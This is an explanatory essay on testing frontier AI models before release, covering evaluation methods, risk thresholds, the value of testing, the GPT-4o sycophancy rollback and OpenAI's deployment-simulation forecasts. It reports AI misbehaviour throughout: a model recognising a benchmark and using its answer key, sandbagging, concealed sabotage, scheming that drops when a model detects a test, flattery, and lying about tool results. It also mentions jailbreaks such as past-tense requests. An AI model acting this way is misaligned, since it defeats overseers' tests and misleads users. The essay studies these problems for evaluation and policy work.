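# Testing frontier AI models before a release or a stock-market listing: what it can show and what it is worth

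## What is tested before a release, by whom, and when

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, estimated that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Before releasing a new model, its developer tests it for dangerous skills and bad behaviour, a step called pre-deployment evaluation. Government institutes and independent laboratories often test it too. In 2026 the tests began to coincide with developers' stock-market listings, which gave investors an interest in the results. Whether a model should be evaluated before a release or a listing depends on how much the tests reveal about its later behaviour and whether anyone would change course because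 of them.

### From the end of training to general release

A model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of a family of three that OpenAI released in 2026, first learns to predict text from a very large body of data. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further to follow instructions. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among the large developers that belong to it, says that a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks whose scores allow comparison between models) might not be informative until after fine-tuning. The most thorough tests of what the model can do usually take place just after instruction fine-tuning and before the developer adds safeguards, the timing given in the Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, because the model is then at its most capable.

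Developers often begin with a quick comparison of the new model and an older one on biology benchmarks. If the new model scores consistently lower, and the developer judged the older one safe to release, the new one probably adds little risk. If it scores higher, testers can look for a bottleneck, meaning a step that would stop a novice from making a biological weapon, such as one that requires laboratory skill, and check whether the model removes it. If no bottleneck remains, they can have novices work through a simulation of a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some without, and compare the results.

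By the time a model is tested before release, the company's own staff may already be using it. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading developers have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's documentation, reports that OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra internally, under controls similar to those for outside customers, before releasing it later in 2026.

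Outside testers work to tight deadlines. They include METR, a non-profit research group, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes several tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. A worrying result triggers another week or two of manual work by experts. A large jump in capability can justify several weeks of trials with human participants and red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker. The institute's staff thought the science was too new for a pass to count as a "certification" that a model is safe.

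Outside testers also depend on developers for access. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Developers also decide how to respond to the testers' findings. Shakeel Hashim objected in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that companies have no obligation to listen to the institutes they invite in.

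OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, along with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests. OpenAI wrote in the card that it would continue testing during the preview. It published another card at general release, with the same headline risk ratings, and in August it assessed updated versions for ChatGPT. AISI's staff listed several good reasons to keep testing after release, including new tools such as web search, longer inputs, and tricks that outsiders discover for getting more out of a model.

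### What the tests look for

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. AISI, for instance, uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must use hacking skills to find a flag hidden in a target computer system.

An alignment evaluation measures how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI tests whether a coding agent deletes a user's data without warning and whether it asks before taking a step that matters. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5 scored 94% on asking for confirmation in general and almost 100% for financial transactions, but worries that the model might not ask before actions nobody had thought to check.

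A safeguard evaluation measures whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop misuse. For example, testers might use adversarial prompts to try to get the model to help create a new pathogen. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers all of this, and Anthropic wrote that the results informed its choice of safety standard for the release.

The same dangerous skill may get two scores, one with the safeguards off and one with them on. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that either score alone misleads. Users find jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals. Customers with permission to fine-tune a model can train the refusals away, and a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) escapes the developer's filters altogether. The score without safeguards approximates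 what such people could obtain. The score with safeguards is closer to what an ordinary customer meets, but it sets only a minimum for the possible harm, since no tester finds every jailbreak. Together the two scores point to different decisions:

| Safeguards off | Safeguards on | What Bowen and colleagues concluded |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to offer online, and even to publish the weights |
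| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | Possibly safe now, but the refusals need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous capability found | Refuses reliably | Restricted online access may be safe; keep the weights private and guard them against theft |
| Dangerous capability found | Often complies | No deployment of any kind until the safeguards are stronger |

When they reviewed company reports in early 2025, few contained both scores, and outside evaluators had mostly tested models with the safeguards on.

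Classifiers can make a large difference to test results. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 scored far ahead of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tests such as exploit development (writing code that uses a software flaw to break into a system). Its sister model, Claude Fable 5, has classifiers that detect cyber requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, so it performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Fable 5's result is evidence about the classifiers and applies only while they work.

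### What a threshold does

Test results change little unless someone has decided beforehand what to do about them. Many developers have published safety frameworks for this purpose, built on what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments. Each commitment sets a capability threshold and the measures the developer will take if a model reaches it. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy a biological or chemical weapon, the developer will add security, access controls and real-time monitoring.

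OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. OpenAI requires safeguards for a "High" model, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A "Critical" model could create unprecedented routes to such harm, and under the framework its further development should stop until safeguards and security meet a stricter standard. In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

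Developers seldom withhold a model because it crosses a risk threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for both cyber and biological risk, added matching safeguards, and released it. It also released GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached Critical for cyber risk, with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet. The same label can mean different things at different companies. In Meta's framework, as it stood at the start of 2026, "High" meant that the model would not be released.

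An inconclusive test can still trigger a commitment and change a developer's decision. In 2025 several developers applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

Much still depends on judgement. Anthropic observed some increases in misaligned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, including a greater ability to conceal sabotage, but decided that none of them affected its deployment assessment. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation or nuclear power, and that outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies comply with them.

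### Why a result can mislead

A low score may mean that the model lacks a skill or that the testers failed to bring it out. Trying to bring out a model's skills is called elicitation. Testers do this with better prompts, extra training on similar tasks, attempts to break the safeguards, and "scaffolding", which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work in several steps. AISI's staff admitted that they had a long way to go before they could claim to bring out as much capability as a well-motivated attacker might. If testers tune a model on the same tasks that they later score, they overestimate its abilities, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

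The right reasoning effort for a test depends on what the test is meant to find out. For its August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. It ran tests for disallowed content at the lowest setting in use, because most conversations use that setting.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while working through the web research benchmark BrowseComp, inferred that the questions came from a benchmark because they were oddly specific. It then found the answer key and used it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the same model could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

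Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, put the problem into a short formula. Let P_T be the rate of some behaviour in contexts that look like tests, and P_D the rate in contexts that look like ordinary use. The evaluation differential is then

ED = P_T − P_D

Suppose a model schemes, meaning that it covertly works against its instructions, in 5% of test runs, and the developer will tolerate up to 10% in real use. The model appears to pass. But suppose other evidence shows that it holds back when it detects a test, putting ED (the test rate minus the rate in real use) at −20 percentage points. The rate in real use is then 5 − (−20) = 25%, well above the limit. These numbers are invented, but experimental evidence supports the mechanism. When OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, covert behaviour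 increased, and when they introduced reasoning about evaluation, it decreased.

Running more tests of the same sort does not help, because two models can have the same average result but different EDs. In a batch where half the prompts look like tests and half look like ordinary use, one model might misbehave on every test-like prompt and none of the others, while a second misbehaves half the time on both kinds. Both average 50%, but ED is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.

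How much this matters depends on the claim. A model that wrote a working exploit in a test can write one, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim about how often a model does something is weaker, and if the claim is that deception stays below some limit, the true rate may be above it. Using the formula is also hard because the tester has to estimate P_D before release. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that some tests, such as purpose-built attack scenarios, have no ordinary counterpart.

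Predictive validity is how closely a test result matches what later happens in real use. Carroll (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, judged that most pre-release evaluations give limited evidence of how often bad behaviour will occur, because they cover too few situations, choose unrepresentative ones and usually look like tests. OpenAI acknowledged the last of these problems in its card for GPT-6 Astra, which listed evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment results show.

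### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's performance in pre-deployment tests and in real-world use. They also concluded that reliable testing had become harder over the previous year, as models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests.

Part of the gap comes from mismeasurement. Many benchmarks rely on multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer using shortcuts that wouldn't work elsewhere. Some dangerous skills are hard to test directly because the test itself would be dangerous. In experiments, models have also performed worse in evaluations than in other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging. Scores can also be too high. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then built an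 internal version because it was concerned about contamination, which is when a model's training data includes test material.

Even a sound benchmark may predict little about how a model behaves in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Another study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting found that models that had done well on benchmarks gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

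Testing before a release can miss failures that nobody anticipated. For example, researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense, which was not an obvious thing to test for beforehand. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people might misuse their systems. Such a list is also hard to complete for frontier models, since what a model can do depends on the prompt, the tools and the software around it. Better benchmarks can reduce mismeasurement, and more realistic tests can bring results closer to real use. For failures that nobody has listed, however, releasing the model to a small group of users first and monitoring its use closely probably offers a better chance of early warning than another month of laboratory testing.

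### A release and a listing

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. In the United States, the company files a registration document, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. Form S-1 includes the prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts and its main risks to possible investors. Tests of a finished model bear directly on whether to release it. A release exposes users to the model, along with third parties who never chose to use it, though a developer that runs the model on its own servers can limit access at first, widen it later or withdraw the model. For investors, the tests are one piece of evidence about a company that will keep training new models, and the next one may behave differently.

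## The arguments for and against testing first, worked through with numbers

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body that would test frontier models before release. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days ahead. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. In June Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked for something stronger, a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

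Testing first therefore has powerful backers, most of whom run the companies whose models would have to be tested. Some critics expect testing to hold back useful models, while others expect dangerous ones to pass.

### The case for testing first

A release cannot be undone once a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release decisions, therefore assigns such releases a one-off cost. Even if a model can be withdrawn, the harm may be permanent. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, points out that liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the damage afterwards. Nobody can pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so testing has to come first.

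The best reply is that developers run most frontier models on their own servers, so they can release a model in stages and withdraw it if it proves faulty. This works for faults that show up early and do limited damage, such as a coding agent deleting files, but it works badly for a fault that causes a disaster the first time it appears.

Developers also have a reason to release too early, because they collect the revenue and bear only part of the harm. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that competition makes this worse, because companies put immediate deployment ahead of careful evaluation. A required test would slow all developers equally.

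But outside testers don't automatically correct the bias. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early AI audits in which the developer chose the external assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. The developer's incentives are a better argument for independently funded testers with a right of access than for testing in general.

A test result can also change a model's safeguards. In established risk management, a company assesses a product, adds protections, and assesses it again until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a frontier model, a worrying cybersecurity result might lead the developer to add a filter and then test whether it works. A developer could instead apply its heaviest safeguards to every strong model, much as several did in 2025 when they could not rule out danger, and skip the wait for tests. This is sometimes sensible,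 but heavy safeguards also block legitimate users, including security staff and biologists, so it is useful to know which ones a model needs.

Finally, testing leaves a record that outsiders can check. Torchbearer Community, a group that trains people to press for AI safety in politics, credits outside evaluators with much of what the public knows about scheming, biological risk and models' ability to work autonomously. The record has gaps, though. METR's chief executive told an interviewer that METR did its early work under non-disclosure agreements and had no formal permission to alert anyone to a worrying finding.

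### The case against

Delaying a release also does harm, and it may hurt defenders more than attackers. Commey considers a model that could help both attackers and defenders of computer systems. If the developer withholds it, a state agency or a well-funded criminal group may steal the weights or use a comparable foreign model, while a small organisation that needs it for defence waits. Commey's baseline assumes that a sophisticated attacker takes about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and an ordinary defender about 1.43 years. On these assumptions, after one year of withholding, an attacker has about a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and a defender about 50%, so releasing the model at that point would help defenders more than attackers.

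Those rates are assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that release is usually right. Opportunistic attackers, who have few other routes to such a model, would get nearly the full benefit of a release. At the same rates, about 7.5% of sophisticated attackers and 5.6% of defenders would find a substitute during a 30-day review, a small difference. Commey's argument therefore applies much more to long or indefinite withholding than to a month of tests.

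A month of tests can turn into indefinite withholding if nobody has said what counts as a pass. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, raised this problem in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in June 2026, after the US government had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable over security fears and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies. He argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer would have to do to win approval, and he expected every request to be refused until a standard existed. Ball accepts that the risks are serious. A published standard and a fixed deadline would meet much of his objection, although writing the standard is the hard part.

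Another objection is that tests miss too much. Vadlamani and colleagues think that benchmarks run before deployment give only a narrow view of a system, because users, data and connected software all change afterwards. Companies can also build a product to do well on the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. Vadlamani and colleagues would rather audit systems for as long as they are in use. This is a good argument for monitoring after release, but an earlier test that misses half of all problems may still catch enough to be worth its cost.

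A pass can reassure people more than it should. Developers increasingly justify a release with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases can create a false sense of safety because they cannot rule out risks that nobody has identified. Defenders of testing can reply that evaluators such as AISI decline to call any model safe. Evaluators would help more if they also estimated how often their tests miss a flaw, because readers could then work out how much a pass should reassure them.

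Rivals may release their models without waiting for tests. Hassabis wants his rules to cover every frontier model regardless of origin, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how a US body would compel Chinese developers to submit theirs. The founder of one such developer, Zhipu AI, argues that security comes from broad access. If a rival is about to release a comparable model, withholding one's own prevents less misuse, because some of it will happen anyway. This does not apply to faults peculiar to one model, such as a customer's agent exceeding its instructions, because a competitor's launch does nothing to protect that customer.

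### Who should have to prove what

The objection from the opposite side is about the burden of proof. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Torchbearer Community and an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that outside testing lets a company carry on until somebody else shows that a system is dangerous. Because leading researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it, he thinks companies should have to prove that their work is safe before they continue. Many of those researchers also see danger in development itself, which a test before release comes too late to prevent. An earlier forum post, *Shifting the burden of proof*, describes the same problem in testers' daily work, where people assume a model is safe if testers find no evidence of danger.

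The opposite rule applies to medicines. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid version of a common drug for throat infections. Its laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company shipped 633 crates, but nobody tested the liquid for toxicity until patients had died. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to refuse a drug, and it could not demand proof that the drug worked. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, a 1962 law gave the agency 180 days and required trials of both safety and effectiveness.

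Aircraft makers face a similar rule, and *Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's procedure to AI. A developer planning a very large training run would first need permission. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the regulator would check the results and, if they satisfied every requirement, issue conditions for use. A model with no evidence either way would stay off the market.

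Two replies to Alfour made good points. One said that in common-law countries the public already bears the burden, because an activity is legal until legislators restrict it. The FDA gained its powers after public disasters and decades of weaker laws, and evaluators are now doing the groundwork for something similar. Another reply called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody has invented yet. Alfour's claim that no regulation demands testing is also too strong, since the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent outside assessment under specified conditions.

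A reply to *Reframing the burden of proof*, another version of the earlier post, objected to the comparison with medicines because the FDA has often kept out drugs that were fairly safe and highly effective. It suggested aviation as the better model. But aviation, unlike AI, has an acceptable frequency for catastrophic accidents, set by the FAA, and engineers know a good deal about how to show that a design meets it. *Certified Safe* lists finding a complete set of requirements, and reliable experiments to show that each is met, among the main problems its own scheme would have to solve.

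The dispute is largely about what to do until those problems are solved. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but showing that it lacks one is much harder. If the maker must prove safety and no method can prove it, approval will always be refused. Ball considers that a failure of government, while Alfour considers it the correct outcome. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a looser group between them that wants to avoid drastic and binding policies until the evidence for them is compelling.

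### What a test is worth

Several of these disagreements are about quantities, and a simple mathematical model shows which ones matter. People usually value information by how much better the expected outcome is if they decide after seeing it instead of before. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) applies this idea to a company that pays people to rate its AI agent. The idea applies equally well to releasing a model.

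Suppose a developer must either release a model or withhold it, and withholding is worth zero. The calculation needs six quantities:

- p, the chance that the model has a serious flaw
- B, the benefit of releasing it
- L, the loss if a flawed model is released, so that such a release is worth B − L overall
- s, the chance that the test catches a flaw when there is one
- f, the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that a sound model fails
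- c, the cost of testing and delay

Suppose also that the developer would release the model if there were no test, and that it obeys the result if there is one. There are four possible cases:

| Case | Chance | Value without a test | Value with a test, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, and the test catches it | p·s | B − L | 0 |
| Flawed, and the test misses it | p·(1 − s) | B − L | B − L |
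| Sound, but the test fails it | (1 − p)·f | B | 0 |
| Sound, and it passes | (1 − p)·(1 − f) | B | B |

The test changes the outcome in only two of them. When it catches a flaw, the developer moves from B − L to zero, a gain of L − B. This happens with probability p·s, so it contributes p·s·(L − B). When it fails a sound model, the developer loses B. This happens with probability (1 − p)·f, so it takes away (1 − p)·f·B. Subtracting the cost of the test gives

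value of the test = p·s·(L − B) − (1 − p)·f·B − c

Here is an example with illustrative numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy and not estimated from any real model. Let p = 0.05, B = 100, L = 1,000, f = 0.1 and c = 5. Releasing without a test is worth 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 on average, so a developer that weighed all the harm would still release. If the test catches 60% of flaws, its value is

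0.05 × 0.6 × 900 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 27 − 9.5 − 5 = 12.5

If the test catches only 20%, the first term falls to 9 and it is worth −5.5. It breaks even when 45·s = 14.5, where s is the share it catches, so s ≈ 0.32.

| Share of flaws caught (s) | Gain from catching flaws | Loss from false alarms | Cost | Value of the test | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27 | 9.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 2.3% |
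| about 0.32 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 5 | 0 | 3.8% |
| 0.2 | 9 | 9.5 | 5 | −5.5 | 4.5% |

The last column shows how much a pass should reassure anyone. With s = 0.6, flawed models that pass make up 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 of all cases, and sound models that pass make up 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The chance that a model which passed is flawed is therefore 0.02 ÷ 0.875, or about 2.3%, down from 5%. With s = 0.2 it is still about 4.5%, so someone who hears that a model passed the weaker test learns almost nothing and may be falsely reassured.

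Even with s = 0.6, about three in four alarms are false, because sound models are much more common than flawed ones. Withholding the model after an alarm is still right, since a 24% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 240, which exceeds the benefit of 100 from releasing it. With s = 0.2, the chance of a flaw after an alarm is only about 9.5%, so the expected loss is about 95 and releasing is slightly better than withholding. A developer free to ignore the result would release the model and lose only the 5 it spent on the test.

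The objection that tests miss too much therefore weakens as the loss grows. If L rises to 10,000 and the developer would still release without a test because most of the harm falls on others, even the test that misses four flaws in five is worth 84.5.

The test's value depends just as much on whose losses are counted. With L = 1,000 and the better test, if the developer bears a fifth of the harm, L is only 200 in its own accounts. The test is then worth 3 − 9.5 − 5 = −11.5 to the developer, although it is worth 12.5 when everyone's losses count. The developer would rather not run the test and, if made to, would rather ignore an alarm. This is the strongest reason for someone other than the developer to require the test, and perhaps to enforce the result.

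The model can also represent the burden-of-proof dispute as a disagreement about p, the chance of a serious flaw. Someone who puts p at 20% values an untested release at 100 − 200 = −100 and would withhold it by default. After a pass on the better test, the chance of a flaw is still 10%, and the expected loss of 100 equals the benefit. For that person, the test cannot justify a release, and the money spent on it is wasted. People who disagree about whether a passed test should settle the matter may therefore agree about how accurate the test is.

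### When nobody acts on the result

If the developer will release the model whatever the test finds, the two value columns in the table of cases are identical. The test then adds only its cost, so it is worth −c to this decision, or −5 in the example, however good it is.

Zhang and Esposito prove the same result for a system already in use: if no repair can be made in response to what an evaluation reveals, the evaluation's net value is minus its cost. They studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. New batches of ratings arrived roughly every two weeks, but the company made only three changes to the live agent's behaviour between late March and the end of August 2026, so many findings could not have affected the agent until some time later, if at all. Zhang and Esposito conclude that a company cannot judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget.

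Hatheway (2026) makes the same point in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writing that a government review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block one. Testing under OpenAI's plan would therefore have value only if the developer, its customers or someone else chose to act on the results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends specifying which decisions depend on an evaluation before building it.

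### What the formula leaves out

It is easy to read too much into a model this small. For example, *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) presents a simplified model in which enough test cases can make the expected harm from a misaligned AI arbitrarily small. In reality, this fails if the AI can sometimes be sure that it is no longer being tested.

Repair is probably the largest omission from this calculation. A developer that finds a flaw can often fix it, add a filter or limit access, and then release. If every alarm leads to a repair that costs 10 and always works, catching a flaw saves 990 instead of 900, and a false alarm costs 10 instead of 100. The better test's value rises from 12.5 to 23.75, and the weaker one's from −5.5 to 3.95. Real repairs sometimes fail, which is why Ziosi and colleagues want a fresh assessment after each one, but a modest test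 can be well worth running when responding to an alarm is cheap.

The calculation also leaves out deterrence. A developer that expects outsiders to examine its model may train it more carefully. If the prospect of a test lowered the chance of a flaw from 5% to 4%, the expected loss would fall by 10 before anyone saw a result, which is twice the cost of the test.

The formula also leaves out what other people, such as customers, legislators and rival developers, can learn from a published result even when the release goes ahead unchanged. For instance, METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete became a main input to *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of when AI might automate AI research. A result that doesn't change the release decision is therefore worth −c to that decision, but it may be worth a good deal to other people.

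The formula also treats s as fixed, but acting on test results may reduce it. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) analyses an AI agent that places some value on its own future deployment. The agent performs at its full ability if test results don't affect deployment, but has an incentive to hide what it can do if they do. That incentive grows with the weight given to the results and with the value of being deployed. For such a system, basing deployment on the results would make the test worth running but also less likely to catch the flaw.

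## Predicting how ChatGPT will behave after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The update had done well in testing. GPT-4o is now several generations old, but tests for dangerous skills would still miss a fault like this one, which showed up in ordinary conversation. In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to forecast everyday misbehaviour before a release, but the published results are mixed.

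### The update that flattered its users

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, finished it on Friday, and watched early use over the weekend. By Sunday staff could see a problem with the model's behaviour. It flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. To limit the effect, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

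The fault came from training. OpenAI improves its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

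Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model with questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, although OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

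No test in the release process measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unease. It relied on the test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because both it and the new training signal relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering users would do well on the test. A larger A/B test would have produced the same misleading result with more precision. The testers' impressions were the best independent evidence available, but OpenAI had no rule for how much weight to give them.

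Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block launches over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even where the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations. Simon Willison, a software developer who had found OpenAI's first statement thin, compared its fuller account to a good postmortem after a service outage (Willison, 2025). A sycophancy test should help to catch the next sycophantic model, but to find faults that nobody has thought of, OpenAI needed a way to see how a new model would behave in ordinary use before releasing it.

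### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation is OpenAI's attempt at this. Carroll and ten colleagues at OpenAI, with Marcus Williams as first author, developed the method, and OpenAI has since applied it to GPT-6 Astra. It has five steps:

1. The team samples user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
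2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds anything important to its list and freezes the instructions for the graders, which are AI models that label each reply. The share of replies showing a behaviour becomes the forecast. If 20 replies in 100,000 falsely claim a web search, for example, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
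5. After the release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

Each replay covers a single reply, so it cannot show how a user and the new model would influence each other over a long conversation. The team tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but saw no meaningful improvement.

The main study used about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The results describe only consumer chat, because the study excluded business customers, OpenAI's coding product Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. It also used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

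GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned content the model should not produce, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concerned its conduct, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The list included encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence and reinforcing delusional beliefs, which are close to sycophancy, but not sycophancy itself.

The team compared its forecasts with two simpler ones. The first was based on the hard prompts in OpenAI's system cards, which are real user prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. For each behaviour, the team used earlier models to estimate how scores on hard prompts related to rates in real use, then applied that relation to GPT-5.4. It could do this for only nine of the content categories. The second forecast was that each behaviour would be as common in the new model as in the old one.

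### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Pooled over the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulation correctly predicted whether a tracked behaviour would become more or less common in 84% of the cases where the behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Among the cases that hard prompts also covered, the simulation was right in 92%, compared with 54% for hard prompts. Its one miss in that group was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 replies while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

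Those percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the hard prompts 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism. No model had failed any hard prompt in that category, so the method predicted no change, which the team counted as wrong. The simulation's lead narrows to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 if extremism is excluded, or to 20 of 27 against 16 of 27 if the smaller changes are included.

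Predicting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, which means that a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might get a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Individual forecasts varied widely. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
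|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting uncertain claims as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking (a faked web search) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

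The simulation detected the tripling of lies about tools, which a developer would want to know about before a launch. But it missed a rise of about two and a half times in encouraging emotional dependence, one of the two behaviours closest to what went wrong with GPT-4o.

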